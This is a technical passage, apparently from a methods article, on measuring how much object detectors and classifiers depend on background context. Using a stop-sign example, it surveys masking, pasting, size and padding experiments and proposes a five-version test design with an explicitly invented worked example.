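To find out what the background contributes, a tester has to change it without changing the object. Masking nearly does this. The tester covers everything outside the object with a neutral fill, and the object keeps its size and position in the image. The stop sign in the road photograph still reaches the detector 10 pixels wide and in the same grid cell. Of the five changes a tight crop makes, masking makes only one, the loss of the surroundings, but it also adds an edge where the sign meets the fill.

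The test has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the original photograph and record the best score for the object, even if it is below the confidence threshold.
2. Mark the pixels that belong to the object.
3. Replace all the other pixels.
4. Run the detector again with the same settings and score the same object.

In step 3, the tester can replace the background with a plain fill or another real scene. A plain fill shows how well the detector detects the object without helpful surroundings. A new scene can also mislead the detector, for instance when the stop sign ends up in a kitchen, so the detection rate should usually fall more than with a plain fill.

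### Where the object ends

The easiest way to mark the object is to keep everything inside its hand-drawn box, as Kayhan and van Gemert did. But boxes also contain background, usually far more than the corners around a stop sign. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut thousands of objects out of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, and the object covered about 53% of its box on average.

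An exact outline avoids this, but a person or a program has to trace it, and the tracing is never perfect. Testers can check whether the errors matter by disturbing the outlines on purpose. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested how well ten networks match an object to others of its kind. They rotated every outline by a random angle, typically about one degree, and retention changed by only 0.35 percentage points on average. That is reassuring for objects of ordinary size, but on a 10-pixel sign, a one-pixel error in the outline is a tenth of the sign's width, and a one-degree rotation doesn't test errors that large.

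The shape of the cut also carries information. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They trained a classifier on objects against black, then tested it on photographs in which a black rectangle hid the object. It scored 24%, compared with 11% for guessing, even though it had never seen a real background in training. It had presumably learned which classes tend to be large or small, and used the size of the rectangle. Such clues are a particular problem for tests that hide the object instead of the background.

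### A plain fill is also a background

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to fill the masked area. The fill may affect the network's output.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and recorded how ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled them. The labels shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". This happened even when the researchers removed the least important squares first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the wrong labels were unrelated to the photograph. Such errors could be mistaken for an effect of the missing content. A solid black background looks less like a crossword, but it is still rare in training photographs.

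One remedy is to train the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier with half of the squares missing, it changed its labels much less. Another remedy is to use a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of squares and can skip some of them. Detectors that begin with convolutional layers can't skip squares this way. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) presents a remedy for classifiers that takes less computation, a linear correction of their output scores. In a detector, this would help only where a box still exists, because correcting scores doesn't restore missing boxes.

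Retraining also shows how much information the object alone contains. A classifier that Xiao and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs scored 86% on ordinary photographs and 63% on objects against a black background. When they trained the same kind of network on objects against black, it scored 84% on such images. The objects therefore contain almost everything needed for this nine-way task, and the first network lost 23 points mainly because it was trained on objects with their backgrounds. It may have relied on those backgrounds, or the unfamiliar black surround may have interfered with its classifications. Retraining would fix either problem, so this result doesn't show which one caused the drop.

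Comparing several background fills takes less work than retraining. Meivar and Avidan mostly used grey, but also tried a blurred version of the real background. Two networks had 9 to 12 points higher retention with blur than with grey, evidently because they could still make out the scene and not because grey itself did harm. When the researchers kept the background's exact colours but shuffled its pixels at random, the gain disappeared, and retention in one of the two networks fell from 76% with blur to 63%. Blur is therefore a poor choice for a tester who wants to remove the context.

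In the same test, softening the sharp edge between the object and the fill changed retention by only 1.2 points on average.

### Traces of cutting and pasting

Using a real photograph as the new background avoids the strange fill, but pasting leaves traces: a fringe of the old background, a hard edge, or brightness that doesn't fit the scene. *ContextShift* trimmed a pixel from each object's edge, softened the edge, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15% and blurred it very slightly. It then repeated the experiment with five strengths of blending, from plain copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the losses varied with the blending, but the differences between suitable and unsuitable scenes remained at every strength, so pasting traces don't explain them.

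A stronger control is to paste the object into a scene that suits it. Xiao and colleagues did this with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, so that a bird moved to another bird's surroundings. These are the accuracies of two networks with the same design but different training:

| Background | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
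| From another photograph of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| From a photograph of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points in total, so without the middle row they would look equally dependent on context. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 14 points even when the new background suits the object, and another 6 when it doesn't. The other network loses 6 and then 14. Much of the first loss presumably comes from rough cutting and pasting, because a program traced the outlines. Some of it may come from context, since another bird's surroundings can still be less helpful than the bird's own.

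The choice of scene also matters. *Noise or Signal* found that 87.5% of its objects had at least one background that made a classifier label the image according to the background. An average over random scenes is a poor guide to the worst ones, and pasting each object into a single scene gives a noisy result. *ContextShift* used 30 scenes per object.

### Which objects stay and which ones count

Other objects are part of the context, so the tester has to decide whether to remove them too. Kayhan and van Gemert left one object visible at a time. The plain-fill test in *ContextShift* kept every labelled object in the photograph, more than seven on average, and replaced only the area between them, so a fork could still appear next to its plate.

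If a test changes the surroundings of only one object, the detection rate should include only that object, because the unchanged objects would dilute the effect. When *ContextShift* rotated a single object in each photograph, for instance, the detector D-FINE missed 87% more of the rotated objects but only 7% more objects overall.

Percentage increases in misses like these also need converting before they can be compared with a detection rate. If a detector misses 10 objects out of 100 and its misses rise by 227%, it now misses 33. Its detection rate falls from 90% to 67%, a retention of 75%. If another detector misses 30 out of 100 and its misses rise by only 90%, it now misses 57. Its detection rate falls from 70% to 43%, a retention of 61%, so it loses more than the first detector despite the smaller percentage increase in misses.

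### Uncovering the surroundings step by step

Uncovering the background in steps shows how much of it is useful. In their COCO experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out everything outside an object's box. They then uncovered margins of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 pixels on each side, and continued in steps of 50 until the whole photograph was visible.

The networks were scored on whether they named the object correctly, with location counting as little as possible. A Faster R-CNN box needed an IoU of only 0.25, a YOLOv3 box only had to have its centre in the right grid cell, and R-CNN was given the correct boxes in advance. The results are therefore classification accuracies, and removing the background could affect detection rates differently.

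R-CNN's accuracy did not depend on the background, as expected, because it crops its input. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were most accurate with 100 pixels of background on each side, reaching 90.2% and 87%. Showing more of the photograph made both slightly less accurate. For three quarters of the classes, accuracy was higher with part of the background than with all of it.

The fixed margin makes this peak hard to apply elsewhere. Adding 100 pixels on each side makes the window five times as wide as a 50-pixel object, but less than twice as wide as a 300-pixel object. The best margin as a share of the object's size could be quite different for the two.

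The effect of removing the background varied widely between object classes. Faster R-CNN did 61% worse on bottles but 2% better on sinks. YOLOv3 did more than 65% worse on baseball gloves, handbags and books, but better on cats, beds and giraffes. Object size may explain some of this, since gloves and books are usually small in photographs and beds and giraffes are usually large, but the researchers did not analyse size separately.

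A reverse experiment blacked out the object and left the background visible. YOLOv3 performed 4.7% better without the object than without the background. Both detectors could still identify many hidden traffic lights, but their performance fell by more than 70% on dogs and fire hydrants.

A typical object fills less than half of the photograph, so hiding the background removes more of the image than hiding the object does. The comparison therefore doesn't show that YOLOv3 gets more information from the background than from the object. The black box over a hidden object also reveals its size, proportions and position. YOLOv3 even recognised television screens 3.5% better when they were hidden, perhaps because a black rectangle looks like a television that is switched off. Books and traffic lights often appear in groups, so the loose rules for location may have counted the detection of a visible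 neighbour as a detection of the hidden object.

Classifiers provide better evidence that a background can suggest the right label. Bersch and colleagues removed objects from ImageNet photographs, used a program to fill the gaps with matching scenery so no black shape remained, and checked each result by eye. Six representative classifiers still gave the missing object's exact label for 13.3% of the backgrounds, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks chose the right class out of nine in 40% to 50% of cases.

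### Small objects lose the most

Meivar and Avidan did separate objects by size, but they measured object retrieval, not detection. Their method, the Keyhole Aperture Probe, works like an image search:

1. A network turns a photograph into a grid of features.
2. The features inside the object's outline are averaged into one list of numbers, the object's descriptor.
3. A search compares this descriptor with those of about 845,000 objects in COCO, leaving out objects from the same photograph.
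4. The search succeeds if the best match belongs to the same class.

The researchers then greyed out everything outside the object in the first photograph and searched again. They still averaged the features over the same outline, so grey areas never entered the descriptor directly. Here are four of the ten networks, with retention also given for the smallest and largest third of objects:

| Network | Full photograph | Object only | Retention | Small objects | Large objects |
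|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 88% | 59% | 67% | 30% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68% | 45% | 66% | 24% | 92% |
| ViT-L | 75% | 44% | 59% | 22% | 90% |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66% | 19% | 28% | 4% | 54% |
| Average of all ten | 70% | 37% | 52% | 20% | 80% |

The effect of size is larger than most of the differences between networks, and it is consistent with what we would expect from receptive fields. The problem also occurs in ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, so it is not specific to transformers. Keeping 5 pixels of background around the object barely helped. The results of 984 searches still changed, for better or worse, compared with 987 when there was no margin.

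In the failed searches, the descriptors had become more like those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. A third of the changed results were kites, which people mostly photograph against an empty sky. The grey area had affected the features inside the outline, so the network treated the object as having a plain background rather than an unknown one. The grey therefore caused some of the loss.

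The grey background can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because real scenes caused similar drops. Using another collection, INSTRE, the researchers pasted objects into random photographs. Accuracy fell in all ten networks, and in eight of them it fell at least as much as it had with grey.

These losses were measured in retrieval, and a detector's could be larger or smaller. Retrieval is easier in that the search has no confidence threshold and receives the object's outline, but it compares a masked object with objects that still have their backgrounds, which lowers the score. Retention also depends on the task. When the networks had to find the same object in other photographs, rather than any object of its class, DINOv2-G retained 98% and the weakest network 20%. The Probe is weaker evidence for any particular retention in a detector than for small objects' greater dependence on context.

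### New scenes behind the same objects

The broadest test on detectors themselves is *ContextShift*, which covers Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer detectors, all with a confidence threshold of 0.25. The plain-fill test used 4,952 COCO photographs. For the main test with real scenes, the researchers chose 1,079 photographs with one object each, from 30 classes that do not include stop signs. They also tested real scenes on the full set of photographs, most of which contain several objects, and scored one randomly chosen object in each. The table shows how much the number of missed objects changed:

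| Detector | Single colour | Soft noise pattern | New scene, full set | New scene, one-object photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +6% | +24% | +27% | +90% |
| D-FINE | +11% | +37% | +57% | +152% |
| Faster R-CNN | +43% | +67% | +72% | +227% |
| RF-DETR | +9% | +23% | +51% | +184% |
| YOLO26 | −3% | +11% | +24% | +159% |

The best-known figures are in the last column, but they don't compare well with the first two columns, which come from different photographs with more objects in them. The full set is a closer comparison, and in it new scenes still harm every detector more than plain colours do, though the gap is much smaller.

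The figures in the last column also depend on how the researchers chose and weighted the scenes. They spread the scenes evenly from very unsuitable to very suitable, which gives rare extremes a lot of weight. When they arranged scenes by a measure unrelated to their appearance, which makes the choice effectively random, misses rose by 40% to 126%. When they arranged scenes by how often the scenes occur with the object, the change ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, especially for badly matched scenes, but the range of 90% to 227% is not a general estimate of how much a new background increases misses.

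### Missing boxes or low scores

A detector can miss an object because its box scores too low, or because no box fits the object at all. Lowering the threshold helps only with low scores. To distinguish the two, the *ContextShift* researchers counted objects that had at least one candidate box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, however low its score, down to a floor of 0.01. They also averaged the best scores of objects that had such a box both before and after the change of scene. They divided the scenes into five equal groups by how well they suited the object:

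| Scenes | Objects with a candidate box | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Least suitable | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second group | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle group | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth group | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most suitable | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least suitable scenes, many objects lost all their candidate boxes, while the boxes that remained scored almost as high as before. Lowering the threshold therefore recovered only some of the missed objects. The middle row also gives a rough check on the effect of pasting. Those objects were cut out and pasted like all the others, but only 3.6% lost their boxes, so pasting alone probably accounts for little of the 22.5%.

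The researchers conclude that a new background mainly prevents the detector from forming candidate boxes. The measurements don't fully establish this, because a box whose score drops from 0.30 to 0.005 counts as missing rather than low-scoring. The average score leaves out these cases, so it understates how far scores can fall. Either way, a tester could not recover those objects by using a threshold of 0.01.

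With plain-colour backgrounds, by contrast, the number of objects with a candidate box fell by 2.8% and scores fell by 3.0%, so weaker scores played as large a part as missing boxes.

### Whether a suitable scene helps

It seems obvious that a detector should do best when an object appears where it belongs. *ContextShift* measures how well object and scene match with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), calculated from about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place:

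NPMI = log(P(both) ÷ (P(object) × P(scene))) ÷ −log P(both)

P(both) is the share of photographs that show this object in this kind of scene. The result is 1 if the object and scene always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in a pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

Detection was best when the scene's suitability for the object was near 0, and worse in both unsuitable and very suitable scenes. The researchers suggest that detectors associate a typical scene with a particular object size, position and lighting, which a pasted object doesn't have.

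The researchers found the same pattern in unaltered photographs, where pasting can't be the cause. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth of object and scene pairs than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth. But this comparison uses different objects in different photographs. The most typical scenes may be more crowded or contain smaller objects, as a bookshop does with books. The researchers did not adjust for crowding or object size, so the unaltered photographs only weakly support their explanation.

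Bersch and colleagues tested 35 classifiers and found no such peak. In all of them, accuracy fell steadily as the object's class became less similar to the class the background came from, by 14.5 points on average between the most and least similar classes. They pasted objects from 918 classes into 260 backgrounds, making about 954,000 images. Similar classes have similar weights in a classifier's final layer, so they used these weights from ten trained classifiers to rank the objects by similarity.

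Pasting probably doesn't explain this decline either. The size, position and shape of the objects hardly varied with distance. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, adjusting for visible edges left the decline almost unchanged. Adjusting for differences between individual cut-outs had a larger effect, but about two thirds of the typical decline remained.

Both studies found that badly matched scenes hurt performance, but their results differ for well-matched scenes, perhaps partly because they define a match differently. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same images by how alike the classes look in example photographs, or by their distance in a dictionary of concepts, accuracy no longer declined steadily with distance. It was lowest at middling distances, whereas detection in *ContextShift* was best there. The decline under their original measure was also only an average, since accuracy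 rose with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds.

An experiment that pastes stop signs into kitchens and beaches should also paste them into other road scenes. The drop in detection rate on the roads measures the effect of pasting in a suitable setting, and any further drop in kitchens and beaches measures the effect of an unsuitable one.

### Is a plain background harmful?

The results for plain backgrounds seem to conflict. YOLO26 missed slightly fewer objects against a single colour, and its average precision rose by about 5%. Classifiers in *How Far Is Too Far?* lost 12 to 16 points when the background was black, white or noise, with little difference between the three. The ten retrieval networks lost about half their accuracy, and YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on some classes.

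Much of this disagreement probably comes from whether other objects were left in the photographs. The mildest result is from photographs that kept all their labelled objects, and the YOLOv3 result is from photographs that kept only one. If neighbouring objects provide most of the useful context, replacing the walls and grass between them should do little harm to detection.

Object size is another likely reason. ImageNet photographs usually show one fairly large object, while COCO contains many small ones. In *ContextShift*, 9.1% of objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels lost their candidate boxes when plain colours replaced the background, compared with 2.8% of all objects.

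Training on more photographs also helps. The classifier in *Noise or Signal* lost 23 points on a black background, but 12 when trained on four times as many photographs. This may be part of why current detectors handle missing backgrounds better than YOLOv3 did, although Faster R-CNN, the oldest design in *ContextShift*, still missed 43% more objects on a single-colour background.

A plain background can also help, partly offsetting the missing context. In the five detectors, false positives fell by 35% to 53%. A plain background may make the object's outline clearer, which Lu and colleagues suspected was why their detector found so many of the printed stop signs.

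A plain background is therefore nearly harmless to most current detectors when the object is large and clear or keeps its neighbours. Removing the background is much riskier for a small object on its own, as a distant stop sign often is. None of these experiments reports results for stop signs on plain backgrounds, so they can't be compared directly with the 2017 fall from 30% to 11%. But the sign is no longer small in a tight crop. If objects depend on their surroundings because they are small, enlarging the sign should have reduced the harm from removing its background, unless the enlargement itself caused problems.

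## Separating lost background from changed size, resolution and position

Cropping could lower a detector's detection rate even if the detector ignores everything outside the object. For example, cropping to a road sign can also make the sign forty times as wide, blur it and put its edges on the border of the image. A detector that never learned to find signs like that may miss many of them, and a tester who compares only full scenes with crops will then wrongly conclude that the detector depends on context.

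### Signs larger than those in training

Researchers often describe an object's size by its relative scale, which *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) defines as:

relative scale = √(area of the object's box ÷ area of the image)

A tight crop raises the stop sign's relative scale from about 0.03 in the road photograph to 1. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) gives the median in COCO as 0.106, with a tenth of objects below 0.024 and a tenth above 0.472. Cropping therefore moves the sign from near the bottom of COCO's range to the top.

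Large signs are also scarce in photographs taken from a car, because a sign moves quickly out of view once the car gets close. In *Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network*, Lee and Kim (2018) used 33,360 training images, only about 620 of which contained a large sign. When they added ten warped copies of each image with a large sign, mAP rose from 83.3 to 84.4. The gain is small, but mAP covers signs of every size, so the improvement on large signs could be greater.

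Singh and Davis varied the sizes that a detector learned from, then scored it on COCO objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, in images enlarged to 1,400 by 2,000:

| Training | mAP on small objects |
|---|---|
| Lower resolution than the test, all objects | 19.6 |
| Same resolution as the test, all objects | 19.9 |
| Same resolution, without objects over 80 pixels | 16.4 |
| Several resolutions, all objects | 19.5 |
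| Several resolutions, each object used only at moderate sizes | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution barely helped. The researchers attribute this to the larger objects, which had become "too big to be correctly classified" and disturbed the training. Leaving those objects out gave a worse result, because it removed about 30% of the examples. However, these scores cover only small objects, so the problem with very large ones is inferred.

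*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) provides more direct evidence from newer detectors. It compared general-purpose versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 with versions trained on VisDrone, a collection of drone images full of small objects. AP on large objects was 58.9 for the general YOLOv5 and 24.0 for the drone version. For YOLOv8, it was 50.4 and 22.6. The drone versions had a smaller drop in AP on medium objects and scored slightly higher on small ones. Drone images also show objects from above, so size is not the only difference, but a new viewpoint alone would probably have lowered AP on small objects too.

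Larger objects are not always easier to find. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), most versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO11 missed medium-sized drones more often than smaller ones. Many of the drones that every detector missed were in front of a building, and this background may matter more than their size.

Suitable training can make a detector much less sensitive to size. In the bluebird study, YOLO-World, which can search for objects it wasn't specifically trained on, had an AP of 0.11 on relatively small birds and 0.21 on larger ones. After training on the birds, it scored 0.52 and 0.53. A tester can't assume that a current model handles every size equally well, because the sizes it handles poorly depend on its training.

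### Enlargement without new detail

Singh and Davis also tested how blur affects a classifier. They shrank ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels and enlarged them again to 224. The classifier made more errors when the intermediate image was smaller. Further training on blurred photographs raised its accuracy above that of a network designed for small images. Some of the errors therefore came from the unfamiliar look of enlarged images rather than from missing detail.

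Enlarging objects can help a detector that has been trained on the resulting size. *Any-scale Object Detection using Arbitrary-scaled Images* (2026) used super-resolution, which enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, to bring objects to a common size, and trained DETR for that size. AP rose from 11.6 to 19.0 on small objects and stayed at about 47 on large ones.

More input pixels do not help every object. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) raised the input width of RF-DETR, a current transformer detector, from 1,120 to 1,344 pixels. AP rose from 0.383 to 0.410 on small insects, fell from 0.526 to 0.500 on medium ones, and did not change on large ones.

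### Changing an object inside its own scene

*ContextShift* includes an experiment that keeps the scene and changes the object. The researchers cut out one object per photograph, resized, rotated or moved it, and used a program to fill the hole with matching background. These are the averages for the five detectors, counting only the altered objects:

| Change to the object | Change in misses | Range across detectors | AP relative to the original photographs |
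|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk | +106% | +41% to +168% | 0.81 |
| Enlarged | −9% | −12% to −5% | 1.05 |
| Rotated | +94% | +62% to +147% | 0.57 |
| Moved | +16% | −0.2% to +41% | 0.94 |

(The paper's summary prints −16.4% for moved objects, but its figures for the individual detectors average +16.4%.)

Shrinking an object while keeping its scene more than doubled the misses, so size alone can change a detection rate a great deal. But cropping enlarges the sign, and all five detectors missed slightly fewer objects when they were enlarged, even though enlargement added blur and no detail. For moderate changes, this is evidence against both size and blur as causes of a loss after cropping.

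This experiment provides little evidence about a sign that fills the frame. Its size changes ranged from 10% to 75%, whereas our crop enlarges the road sign fortyfold. The researchers also enlarged only objects whose boxes covered less than half of the image, and left out any that would have crossed its border. That left 1,376 photographs, compared with 4,952 for shrinking, so the rows for enlargement and shrinking also cover different sets of objects. Enlargement could help detection up to some size and harm it beyond that, in which case this experiment would show only the benefit.

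Rotation lowered AP the most, although it changed neither the scene nor the object's size. Much of this loss came from the training data. Adding about 11,000 images with rotated objects to YOLO26's training set raised its relative AP on rotated objects from 0.59 to 0.82. Adding shrunken objects instead raised its relative AP on shrunken objects from 0.82 to 0.94. Cropping doesn't rotate a sign, but these results make it more believable that other unfamiliar views, such as a sign filling the frame, could also cause misses unrelated to context.

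### Stretched shapes and misplaced boxes

There is less evidence on stretching, but the alternative, letterboxing, also has a drawback. *SkySeaLand* (2026) points out that letterboxing a scene three times as wide as it is high fills about two thirds of the square input with padding.

In *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), the researchers meant to use a wide input for street images but entered the dimensions in the wrong order, making the input 736 pixels wide and 1,280 high. AP fell from 0.327 to 0.306. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP was about the same as before (0.442 compared with 0.439), and it fell only at stricter thresholds. The detector apparently still found the objects but placed its boxes less accurately. The number of pixels also changed, so the researchers do not attribute the loss to shape alone.

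A scoring error can also distort the comparison. The formulas in *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) show that letterboxing and stretching move a point in the photograph to different places in the input. At a 640-pixel input, a point 600 pixels from the top of our 4,032 × 3,024 photograph ends up 175 pixels from the top with letterboxing and 127 with stretching. If the detector uses one method and the scoring program assumes the other, the boxes are 48 pixels apart on a sign only 16 pixels wide, and a correct detection counts as a miss. The mistake has no effect on a square crop because both methods then give the same result. It would therefore lower the measured detection rate only on full scenes, making cropping look less harmful than it is.

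### At the edge of the image

A filter at the edge of an image has no pixels on one side, so most networks add a border of zeros, called padding, around the image and around each later layer's output. In a tight crop, four sides of the octagon touch this padding. The octagon loses its contrasting outline on those sides, and part of it falls in the area that padding affects most. On YOLOv2's 13 by 13 grid, the outermost ring makes up 48 of the 169 cells.

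Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced a traffic-light detector's failure to zero padding. The detector found a light in one frame of a video but missed it in the next, after the view had shifted slightly. When the researchers gave the network a blank image, it strongly favoured "background" in a band near the top. A clearly visible light inside that band scored only 7%, but it scored highly when they shifted the photograph up or down. Replacing the zeros with copies of the neighbouring values allowed the detector to find lights in the band and also improved its performance near the border.

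Uneven padding contributes to such bands. If a padded 3 by 3 filter moves two pixels at a time across an even width, it uses the zeros on the left but not those on the right. In a network that halves its resolution this way five times, the padding is even only when the input width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225 or 641, so it is uneven at the common widths of 416 and 640. YOLOv2 avoids this problem because it shrinks its feature maps with 2 by 2 pooling, which needs no padding.

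The main problem with a tight crop is more likely to be the missing outline than blind bands, because the cell responsible for a sign that fills the frame is in the middle of the grid, as far from the padding as possible. Training may not prepare a detector for a missing outline. Lee and Kim, for example, removed every training image in which a sign touched the border, because they couldn't mark its corners accurately.

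Moving the sign to the centre probably matters little. Detectors score worse near the border. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the outermost fifth of the image's width and height with the central fifth. YOLOv5's AP was 36.0 in the outer zone and 46.7 in the central one, and DETR's was 29.8 and 45.7. But when they cut out 14,976 objects, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on black, the detector they tested did not perform best in the centre. Objects from the centre of the original photographs were easier to detect wherever the researchers put them. Those objects evidently look different, perhaps because photographers focus on them. In *ContextShift*, moving an object by up to 40% of the image's size barely changed YOLO26's misses, although Faster R-CNN's rose by 41%.

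Very small shifts can still change individual results. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) set each COCO photograph in a slightly larger black frame to shift it by a pixel without cutting anything off. Between the best and worst positions for each photograph, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 differed by 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's gap grew to 21.5 points on a sample of 100 photographs.

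These gaps are between extremes, and the unshifted photographs scored about halfway between them. Random shifts therefore shouldn't lower the average much, but they can turn a detection into a miss or the reverse. They can also lower AP without causing any misses. In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) moved a model's predicted boxes by one pixel, which reduced its mAP by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% on small objects. A tester can reduce this noise by running every image at several small shifts and averaging the results.

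### Five versions of each photograph

Separating these causes requires intermediate versions between the scene and the crop. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) tested whether classifiers recognise an object's shape when it appears as a clear patch in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through the patch. The accuracy of one network, DINOv2, was 54.2% once the shape was in the mirror, 15.0% with fog added and only plain grey behind it, and 6.5% on the finished images. The final figure alone would not show that most of this drop came before the unrelated scene was added. The researchers also point out that cropping to the mirror "changes effective scale", so cropping can't isolate one cause.

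For a stop sign, five versions are enough to separate the main effects:

| Version | Width of the sign | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene | As photographed | Real |
| Masked scene | As photographed | Grey |
| Window | 30% of the frame | Real |
| Masked window | 30% of the frame | Grey |
| Tight crop | The whole frame | None |

The window is a square cut directly from the original photograph, so it needs no pasting. For a sign 100 pixels wide, the window is 333 pixels wide, and resizing it to a 416-pixel input makes the sign 125 pixels wide. The masked versions keep only the pixels inside the sign's outline. The tight crop should be square with grey corners, so that it also contains no real background.

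Each pair of versions then measures something different:

- The full scene and the masked scene show what the background contributes when the sign is small.
- The window and the masked window show what it contributes when the sign is larger.
- The masked scene and the masked window show the effect of size, including the extra detail that the window preserves.
- The masked window and the tight crop show the effect of filling the frame. Neither contains real surroundings, so a fall between them is not a loss of useful context.

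Comparing the full scene with the window also measures the effect of size, but isolates it less well because the window leaves out the more distant parts of the street.

Two extra versions can help separate the effect of size from those of detail and contact with the border. The first uses the masked window cut from the photograph after the photograph has been shrunk to the detector's input size, so the sign is large but has only ten pixels' worth of detail. In the second, the sign takes up 80% of the width, with grey around it. If the detector finds the sign at 80% but not at 100%, contact with the border is the likely cause.

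Testers should record each sign's width at the detector's input rather than in the original file. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that resizing consistently moved drones into smaller size classes. Widths measured in the original files would also differ between two cameras with different resolutions, even when the signs were the same width at the input.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tester photographs 200 different stop signs, makes the five versions of each photo, and uses a confidence threshold of 0.25. The detector finds 120 signs in the full scenes (60%), 84 in the masked scenes (42%), 180 in the windows (90%), 170 in the masked windows (85%) and 90 in the tight crops (45%).

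| Comparison | Found in both | Only in the first | Only in the second | In neither | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene, then tight crop | 62 | 58 | 28 | 52 | −15 points |
| Full scene, then masked scene | 80 | 40 | 4 | 76 | −18 points |
| Window, then masked window | 166 | 14 | 4 | 16 | −5 points |
| Masked scene, then masked window | 82 | 2 | 88 | 28 | +43 points |
| Masked window, then tight crop | 86 | 84 | 4 | 26 | −40 points |

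With only the first row, the tester would report a retention of 75% and might blame the missing background for the whole loss. The other rows show that enlarging the sign to 30% of the frame improves detection a lot, but enlarging it to fill the frame undoes nearly all of that gain. The background also matters, much more for small signs than for larger ones.

A sign test on the 14-to-4 split between the window and the masked window gives a p-value of 0.03, which is some evidence that the background still helps at that size. The p-value is 0.002 for the first row and far smaller for the other three.

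Going from scene to crop lowers the detection rate by 15 points, whether the background is masked first or the sign is enlarged first. Masking first gives changes of −18, +43 and −40 points, while enlarging first gives +30, −5 and −40. Removing the background therefore lowers the rate by 18 points at the sign's original size and by 5 points after enlargement, so no single figure is the correct measure of its contribution. A tester should report both figures and the sign size for each.

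A threshold sweep shows whether the misses are low scores or missing boxes. The tester counts the detections again at other thresholds, which requires no new runs if the software saved the low-scoring boxes:

| Threshold | Full scene | Masked scene | Window | Masked window | Tight crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 44% | 24% | 84% | 77% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 42% | 90% | 85% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 60% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
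| 0.01 | 75% | 67% | 95% | 94% | 88% |

The detector finds more signs in the crops than in the scenes at the lowest threshold, 0.01, but fewer at 0.25. It recognises most of the cropped signs but gives them low scores, so whether cropping appears helpful or harmful depends on the threshold.

A detector may report a stop sign in almost any close-up at a confidence threshold of 0.01. To check the low-threshold figures, the tester should run crops of other signs and of red objects at the same thresholds. If the detector reports a stop sign in 60% of those, finding one in 88% of the stop-sign crops is not impressive.

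### What the 2017 test lacked

Lu and colleagues tested two of the five versions, the full scene (30%) and the tight crop (11%). They did not test the masked scene, the window or the masked window, so they could not separate the effect of the background from that of size or the border.

The photographs of the printed crops are the closest to the missing middle versions. With the 65% detection rate at half a metre, the results rise and fall similarly to those in the invented example, but too many other conditions differed for the prints to replace a window.

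Losing the street could have lowered the detection rate for the small signs in 2017 by more than the observed 19 points. In the invented example, masking the background around the small signs lowered the rate by 18 points, but the whole change from scene to crop lowered it by only 15, because the signs' larger size made up for part of the loss. The street could also have contributed almost nothing in 2017, if filling the frame caused most of the misses. The original 100 photographs and the same version of the detector would be enough to find out, because every missing test image can be made by cropping or masking the existing files.

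## What the surroundings of a traffic sign are worth, and how much margin to keep

Stop signs usually stand on a pole beside the road, above the height of a car and just before a junction. Each of these clues could help a detector tell a distant stop sign from another red blob. Other signs also have typical settings, such as a bend, a speed hump or a bus bay, and several signs often share a pole. How much background to keep around a sign depends partly on how much these clues help.

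### Predicting where a sign belongs

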